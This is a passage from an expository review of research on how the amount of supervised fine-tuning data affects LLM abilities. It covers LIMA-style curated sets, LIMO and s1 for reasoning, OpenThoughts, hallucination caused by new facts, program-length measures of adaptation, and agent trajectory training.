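Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had compared abilities in a similar way a year earlier, in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters separately on mathematics, code and general conversations, using from 1/256 to all of each dataset. The table shows the smallest model's results on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

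| Share of dataset | Mathematics examples | GSM8K | Code examples | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7% | 78 | 5.5% |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7% | 312 | 9.1% |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9% | 1,251 | 12.2% |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4% | 5,005 | 11.6% |
| All | 110,142 | 49.1% | 20,022 | 18.4% |

By contrast, general ability, which a judging model scored on MT-Bench, appeared between 336 and 1,344 examples of conversation and improved only slowly after that. The abstract's claim that it plateaued after roughly a thousand examples is a little too strong, because the paper describes a curve that rises almost throughout. In runs that mixed all three kinds of data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 4.41 to 5.24 and then 5.52 as each dataset grew from 1/256 to 1/64 and then 1/16 of its full size.

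The abstract also says that mathematics and code improved consistently, but code did so only in the largest model. The code curves of the two smaller models were irregular, although the dip in the table amounts to a single HumanEval problem. The mathematics curve is much smoother, but its 110,142 examples are different solutions to only 7,500 questions, nearly all of which were probably already in the quarter-sized set. The last increase in data therefore added mostly new solutions to old questions. It also lengthened training, since every model trained for three passes over its data.

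Large amounts of conversation data did little for mathematical skill. After training on all 86,060 conversation examples, the smallest model scored 11.1% on GSM8K, less than it scored after training on 430 mathematics examples. Combining 1/64 of each dataset raised the GSM8K score from 22.7% to 25.8%, but combining the full datasets lowered it from 49.1% to 47.5%. A developer who needs a lot of data for one skill may therefore have to give up a little of another.

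Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied how the value of more examples depends on the base model. They tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarising, and fitted the test loss with a joint law:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(X, D) = \frac{A}{X^{\alpha} D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here X is the number of parameters and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large X and D became, so training can reduce only the first term. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the fitted exponents for tuning all of a model's weights.

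| Task | α | β | Reduction from doubling the model | Reduction from doubling the data | Data increase equal to doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.15 | 30% | 10% | 11 times |
| English to Chinese | 0.34 | 0.14 | 21% | 9% | 5 times |
| Summarising | 0.24 | 0.087 | 15% | 6% | 7 times |

Because the two factors multiply, extra examples reduce loss less in a larger base model. For German, doubling the data would lower a 16-billion-parameter model's loss about a quarter as much as a 1-billion-parameter model's. This fits the curated-set view, which applies only to strong base models. In the Scale AI study, however, larger models generally gained more from extra data. That study measured accuracy rather than loss, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

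Zhang and colleagues wrote that small datasets can give decent results, but that larger ones still help, especially when the application is well defined. Their experiments don't show where a small set stops being enough. When they tuned all of a model's weights, their smallest training set had 100,000 examples. They also trained and tested each model on one kind of task, much as in older studies of supervised learning. They warned that the law might not extend to more open-ended tasks.

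When a model was specialised by tuning all its weights, adding more data often made it worse at using solved examples in its prompt. Training only a small number of added parameters largely avoided this, but models trained this way gained less from extra data.

### Teaching new facts

The hypothesis also concerns knowledge, which is easier to test because an experimenter can choose facts that a model could not have seen. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. One event was that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. A direct question about it asked which artist had the most streamed song, and a two-step question asked who that artist's father was.

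The team compared the base model with a version already tuned on 2,700 examples of step-by-step question answering, none of them about the new events. They then either trained each model on the direct questions and their answers or gave it the relevant event in the prompt.

| How the model got the new facts | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Reasoning-tuned model, direct | Reasoning-tuned model, two-step |
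|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Trained on them | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning can add facts. The direct scores after training mainly reflect memorisation, because the model had trained on those questions, but the two-step scores also rose. This contradicts the strongest version of the hypothesis, that all knowledge comes from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues claimed only that almost all of it does, and 100 facts are very few compared with what a model learns in pretraining.

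The last row of the table is better evidence about skills. Even when given the event, the base model answered only 34% of the two-step questions, while the reasoning-tuned model answered 71%. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the base model's errors. The 2,700 examples either taught it to combine facts or showed it that it should, and the experiment can't show which.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured a harmful effect of teaching facts this way. They used questions with short factual answers, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. For each question, they gave Google's PaLM 2-S base model ten different prompts with solved examples and collected 17 answers to each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they labelled the fact unknown. They then tuned copies of the model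 on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Performance on the test questions usually peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. With further training, the models learned them too, and test accuracy fell. A linear model described the pattern well:

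$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

N_known and N_unknown are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, and |D| is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%.

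The damage was worst for a model trained only on unknown facts. When training stopped early, it still correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions that the base model had reliably got right, but after 50 passes through the training data it answered only 55.8% of them. The training failed to add general knowledge and also made the model lose some of what it could previously answer.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it more efficiently. In support of the second claim, they found that the best training examples were facts the base model got right only sometimes, rather than always, and that training on these improved its answers to similar questions. So the choice of fine-tuning examples affects how much of its existing knowledge a model can use.

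A larger set of factual answers is likely to include more facts that the base model lacks, and training until the model has learned them all may make it less reliable, which complicates the case for volume. Small sets have a related problem, since developers often train on them for many passes. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most experiments have used short factual questions, so the risk may be smaller for longer answers. It also describes a possible mechanism, attributed to Sun and colleagues (2025), in which a model that learns a new fact becomes more likely to produce the names in that fact even in unrelated contexts.

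### Measuring the length of an adaptation

To compare the different kinds of evidence about the hypothesis, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common measure, which they call task complexity. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

T is the task, δ the target score and P a program. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would have to handle both English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. But if the program can use a pretrained model's weights θ without counting them towards its length, it may need only a few lines of instructions. The complexity given the model is

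$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

where P_θ is a program with access to the weights. The difference between the two values is the amount of information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many tasks with a high complexity have a low one once a pretrained model is available.

No method can calculate the shortest program, so the team built short ones and measured their lengths. Some contained a prompt, some contained compressed training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and others contained a small set of extra weights to add to the model. Each program's length is only an upper bound, since a shorter program might do the same job. The team ran the tests on SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and on Olmo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion.

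| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K | 625 kilobytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B, GSM8K | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

Without any adaptation, none of the three models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. With an addition of 545 bytes, Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2%. That is far too little to teach a model school mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. Adding 151 kilobytes raised the score by another six points, and much longer programs did not improve on that substantially.

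SmolLM3 needed a much longer program, 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best score. That is roughly the size of the whole model at two bytes per weight, so the program may have contained a complete tuned copy. This is the most striking figure in favor of the view that tuning adds a lot, but it is only an upper bound. The team puts its largest training dataset at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program that contained this dataset and repeated the training could in principle be more than a thousand times shorter, although the team's own programs of that kind evidently did not reach the same score.

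The team also ran the tests on versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B that their developers had already post-trained, or tuned after pretraining. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. The post-trained models also gained hardly anything from programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes. The developers had included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of this effect.

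### Why both sides can cite the result

Supporters of the hypothesis can cite the 545-byte program, and critics can cite the gains that took megabytes or gigabytes and the 24 points that post-training added to SmolLM3's best score. The definition allows for both because it depends on the target score, δ. Reaching a low δ may take only a prompt, while reaching one close to perfection may take an enormous amount of information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer the Scale AI team's finding that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score. They argue that this finding is compatible with a short program bringing the model most of the way.

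This resolves part of the disagreement, but the team found no principled way to say how short a program or how high a score would make an adaptation superficial. It therefore reports the whole trade-off and sets no threshold, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute in this form. The method is also better at supporting the hypothesis than at opposing it, because finding a short program proves that one exists, whereas finding only a long one doesn't rule out a shorter one.

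Program length is also weak evidence of how many examples a developer needs. The team counts only the contents of the final program, not the data or computation used to find it, so a small set of extra weights counts as a short program even if producing it took the full training set. The 151 kilobytes are therefore an estimate of how much information was enough to adapt Olmo 3, and a developer might still need a large dataset to work out what those 151 kilobytes should be.

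## Whether reasoning and agent tasks need volume

School mathematics had been the clearest case of scores rising with more training examples. In early 2025, however, two research groups reported that about a thousand examples were enough for competition mathematics, which is harder. Both groups trained reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps, often thousands of tokens, and check and correct themselves before answering. The dispute over volume then resumed, first over reasoning models and later over agents, which act through software tools.

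### Eight hundred problems

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They began with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, and then kept only those that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. Models including DeepSeek-R1 wrote many of the candidate solutions. The team kept correct solutions that were well organised and included frequent checks of earlier steps.

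The team tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Its score on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, it rose from 79.4% to 94.8%. The team also tuned the same model on two much larger public datasets.

| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 | 49.9 |
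| NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 32.3 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 72.8 |

LIMO's abstract compares its 57.1% on AIME with the 6.5% from NuminaMath, but NuminaMath contains ordinary step-by-step solutions rather than the long chains of a reasoning model. OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison because its solutions came from DeepSeek-R1. It trailed LIMO on AIME by about seven points, or two problems. Training on it also lowered the model's score on Chinese primary-school mathematics from 56.7% to 39.0%, which is strange given that the solutions came from a strong reasoning model. Something other than the number of examples probably limited that run's scores.

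Two smaller experiments suggest why LIMO's examples worked. With the same 500 problems, the best-written solutions led to an AIME score about 15 points higher than the worst. The better solutions also tended to be longer, so length may explain some of the gain. LIMO also compared three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The hardest set, taken from past AIME papers, raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%. Those problems were also the most similar to the test, which may explain part of the gain, although the model tuned on them did best on MATH500 too.

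Ye and colleagues concluded that a model with enough knowledge from pretraining needs only a few precise demonstrations of how to use it. This extends the superficial alignment hypothesis from an assistant's manner to difficult reasoning. But they never tuned a model on a larger part of their own pool, so their main comparison has the same weakness as LIMA's comparison with Alpaca. The small set differs from the large ones in much more than size.

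### A thousand out of 59,000

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, made the missing comparison between a small, selected training set and the full pool it came from. They collected about 59,000 questions, had a Google Gemini model write the reasoning and answers, and chose 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety of subject. They then tuned the same Qwen model separately on this set, on other sets of 1,000 and on the whole pool. The last column shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

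| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by all three criteria | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Random | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Longest reasoning | 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The 1,000 selected examples did about as well as the full pool, with a difference of one problem on AIME. This is better evidence than anything in LIMA that a small curated set is enough, because the small set was drawn from the large one and every test had known answers.

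The model trained on the random thousand examples scored almost 17 points below the one trained on the full pool on AIME, but only about two points below it on MATH500. On AIME, the harder test, a developer could therefore get a good score either by choosing examples carefully or by using all of them. Choosing carefully saved a great deal of computation, but it required producing and screening 59,000 examples first.

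### What the starting model had already learned

LIMO and s1 both started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models rather than base models. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the Instruct models on more than a million supervised examples, followed by reinforcement learning. LIMO therefore added its 817 examples to a model already fine-tuned on over a thousand times as many. Its result shows that a well-trained assistant needs few additional examples to become a reasoning model, but doesn't show how many a base model would need.

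Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis depends on the starting model. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size, scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500 after they tuned it on the same data. They attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining, which included more and better mathematics and code. Both were chat models, though, so differences in their earlier fine-tuning may also have contributed.

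The same examples can therefore be plenty for one model and far too few for another. This fits the curated-set view, but it also means that some of the data had moved to an earlier stage of training, which a count of fine-tuning examples doesn't include.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tested how much reasoning ability a model has before it is tuned for reasoning. They first applied reinforcement learning to a single problem with a known answer, to teach the model the expected format. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common of its own 32 responses. They did this with both base models and versions that other groups had tuned for reasoning.

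Before this training, the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. A 3-billion-parameter Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH500, and the gap between it and a tuned version shrank from 49 points to about six. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. The result supports the idea that the base models already had most of the ability. But the second stage of training runs for 300 steps, which is enough that it may also have improved the models' reasoning.

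The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were an exception and kept their lead. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company made them by tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its own system. Wang and Heckel credit the strong teacher, but the size of the dataset could also be responsible.

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model can be roughly compared with LIMO because it started from the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size. It scored 94.3% on MATH500, practically the same as LIMO, and 72.6% on AIME, about 15 points higher than LIMO. The training examples and test settings differed, so volume may explain only part of that gap. Still, the comparison shows that a small training set can match a large one on an easier test but fall well behind on a harder one. LIMO also depended partly on the larger dataset, because Ye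 and colleagues used the distilled model to screen their problems and write some of the candidate solutions.

### More than a million worked solutions

*OpenThoughts* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that more data improves reasoning. Guha, Marten and colleagues built a public dataset through more than 1,000 controlled experiments, separately testing where to get questions, which ones to keep, which model should answer them and how to filter the answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving as they enlarged the dataset to 1.2 million examples of mathematics, code and science. The final model scored 53% on AIME 2025.

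Several of their findings went against the usual advice about curation. Discarding answers that seemed wrong brought no significant improvement. Questions from one or two of the best sources worked better than a mixture from eight or sixteen. However, it did help to choose difficult questions or ones that led to long answers, as LIMO and s1 had done.

The team had the teacher model, QwQ-32B, answer each question 16 times, which implies that the 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 different questions. The dataset grew largely through new solutions to the same problems, which supporters of task breadth would expect to add little. This approach fits the result of *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, in which many solutions to a few problems worked about as well as a few solutions to many problems.

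OpenThoughts contradicts s1 less directly than it appears to. Its model had less than a quarter as many parameters as s1's, and smaller models may need more demonstrations to learn long reasoning. It also covered three subjects. A larger dataset normally brings more training too, which Kopiczko and colleagues found can matter a great deal for this kind of data. Even so, a developer who stopped at 1,000 examples for a model like the one in OpenThoughts would probably have missed a large part of the possible gain.

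### Which thousand?

Whether 1,000 examples are enough also depends on which examples are used. Wang and Heckel tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same training settings, each on 1,000 examples from a different reasoning dataset. They used all of s1K-1.1, a version of the s1 set, and sampled randomly from three much larger datasets, including the one that Guha and colleagues built. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points across the four models, and scores on AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, another competition benchmark, also varied substantially.

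This range is wider than LIMO's whole gain on MATH500. The experiment does not separate the causes, because the datasets differ in questions, teacher models and solution length. Any effect of length could be an artifact of the token limit. Wang and Heckel cut responses off at 3,072 tokens in their other reasoning tests, and if they did so here, a model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning would often have been cut off before it finished. LIMO's developers allowed more than ten times as many tokens.

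In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write that supervised fine-tuning for reasoning "appears to be less dependent on data quantity" than is generally assumed for large models. They think the structure and quality of the examples matter more. They cite a study in which training on as few as ten examples with deliberately corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Incorrect content can hardly teach mathematics, so the model presumably learned only to write out its reasoning at length.

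The survey adds less independent support than it seems to. It cites LIMO and s1 for its statement that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough, but those two papers used closely related methods and the same starting model. Its discussion of quantity omits the gains up to 1.2 million examples. Yu and colleagues also warn that many conclusions in this literature are only correlational, since changing one property of a dataset tends to change several others. They list data quantity among the properties that need more controlled study.

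Their wording is reasonable if it means that the first thousand examples produce most of the improvement. A model can gain 40 points from 817 examples and a further 15 from several hundred thousand. The model's intended use determines whether the second gain is worth pursuing.

### Training agents on recorded work

Agent tasks require actions as well as reasoning. To fix a bug, an agent must find the right files, edit them, run tests and react to the results, often over dozens of steps. Each training example is therefore a trajectory, a complete record of a model's reasoning and actions on one task.

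In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of training trajectories, or recorded attempts at a task, affects performance. Two strong open models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, attempted each software issue three to twelve times inside a working copy of the program. The researchers kept the attempts that passed all the tests and dropped issues that the models always or never solved. They then tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the remaining trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects.

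As the training data grew from nothing to 60,000 samples, the share of issues resolved rose from 6.2% to 57.8%. The increase was roughly logarithmic, and Song and colleagues report that returns fell beyond 48,000 samples. The model's average attempt also shortened from about 115 turns to 94.

The 60,000 samples may not all be different, which would weaken this apparently strong support for the volume view. The paper's summary of its data lists 12,567 trajectories after filtering, and the team trained for five epochs, which makes 62,835 presentations, close to the reported figure. If the team counted this way, the number of distinct examples was about a fifth of the reported number, and the curve shows the combined effect of more examples and more training.

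The starting point is uncertain too. The 6.2% in the paper's main results was measured with OpenHands, a different scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) from the one used for SWE-Master. Some of the early rise may therefore come from the change of scaffold, and some from the model learning to issue valid commands.

The levelling off beyond 48,000 is also hard to establish, because going from 48,000 to 60,000 is only about a third of a doubling. On a logarithmic curve that gains five points per doubling, this step would add 1.6 points, which a test of 500 issues can barely detect.

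Filtering the examples for difficulty raised the share of issues the model resolved from 54.2% to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning raised it to 61.4%. Both gains are small compared with the 50-point rise from training on trajectories.

Even 12,567 trajectories are a large dataset when measured in tokens. A single trajectory could run to 80,000 tokens, and nine of that length contain more text than all of LIMA's responses. Much of a trajectory is output from the program and its tests, which the team left out of the loss, but counting examples still understates the size of agent datasets.

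### When more fine-tuning makes a model worse

More examples can also do harm if the model has already learned to respond well. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) extracted about 351,000 sets of how-to instructions from web pages and used 7,000 of them as a test. A judging model checked answers for mistakes serious enough to stop a reader from reaching the goal. The tested models only described the steps for tasks such as selling a flat or glazing nuts, so the test measures written planning, not tool use.

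The team then tuned six models for one epoch on 100,000 of the remaining examples. Each score is the percentage of responses with no serious mistake.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 32.0 | 33.1 | 100 | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 35.5 | 35.2 | 112 | 88 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 24.9 | 26.1 | 97 | 88 |
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 29.7 | 28.5 | 90 | 85 |
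| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 35.3 | 32.5 | 99 | 84 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | 30.2 | 22.1 | 102 | 74 |

The base models barely changed, and all three instruction-tuned models got worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that the training had the wrong objective. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce one particular set of steps, whereas the judge accepts any set that works.

Shorter responses may explain much of the fall in scores. The tuned models wrote shorter instructions, and the team's analysis found that the judge was less likely to pass these. For the Olmo model, each percentage point of extra length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.2% higher odds of success, and its responses shrank by about 28 percentage points. If the relationship were causal, this would lower its score from 30.2% to about 24%, which is most of the fall. The model may have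 lost useful detail, or the judge may simply have favored longer answers.

Reinforcement learning on the same kind of data had the opposite effect. Three already tuned models improved by 10 to 13 points when trained with the judge's verdict as the main reward and a second reward for keeping responses near the reference length. If each of the 1,000 training steps used one batch of four prompts, this took about 4,000 prompts, compared with 100,000 examples for the fine-tuning. Here the type of training mattered far more than the amount of data. But the experiment used only one size of fine-tuning set, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning on 1,000 examples would have given better results.

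### The size of published recipes

Developers who release complete assistants mostly use far more than a thousand examples. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one such recipe. The Allen Institute for AI followed it with *Olmo 3* (2025), and Hugging Face published its own recipe in *SmolLM3* (2025). The table lists these alongside DeepSeek-R1 and the more recent but much narrower SWE-Master.

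| Recipe | Date | Supervised fine-tuning set | Source of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | About 939,000 examples | People and several models, including GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Thousands of examples at first, later about 800,000 | Mostly DeepSeek's own models |
| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 1.8 billion tokens | Mostly other models, including Qwen3-32B |
| Olmo 3 Think | November 2025 | About 2.3 million examples | Mostly DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B |
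| SWE-Master | February 2026 | About 60,000 samples, possibly counting repeats | GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 |

These recipes are all open. Song and colleagues complain that many of the best systems are closed, so outsiders cannot see how the developers built the training data.

Dataset sizes are weak evidence that volume helps, because machine-written examples, like FLAN's templated ones, are easy to add in large numbers. LIMO's developers had to read and compare solutions, so their method naturally produced a small set.

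A general assistant also has to cover many skills, so its dataset may need to be large even if each skill needs only a few thousand examples. At 5,000 examples each, 100 skills would need half a million. SmolLM3's developers, for example, found too few reasoning examples in some areas, such as multi-turn conversation, and used Qwen3-32B to generate more. They had also trained the model on billions of tokens of reasoning before supervised fine-tuning, so the table understates how much reasoning data it was trained on.

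Tülu 3's developers did test the effect of size. They trained on smaller samples that kept the proportions of the full mixture, so the range of skills stayed much the same. Average performance kept improving up to the full set, with especially large gains in school mathematics, but scores fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The larger samples probably also meant longer training, but the test is still better evidence for volume than the size of any recipe alone. The developers stopped at 939,000 examples partly to keep other prompts for preference training.

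DeepSeek trained R1 on a small set of examples and later on a large one. A few thousand long examples were enough to give the model a readable way of reasoning before large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then used the improved model to write about 600,000 reasoning examples and added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. Guo and colleagues did not report how a smaller second set would have performed. The second set's size may reflect how much the model still had to learn, or only how easily the company could produce more examples.
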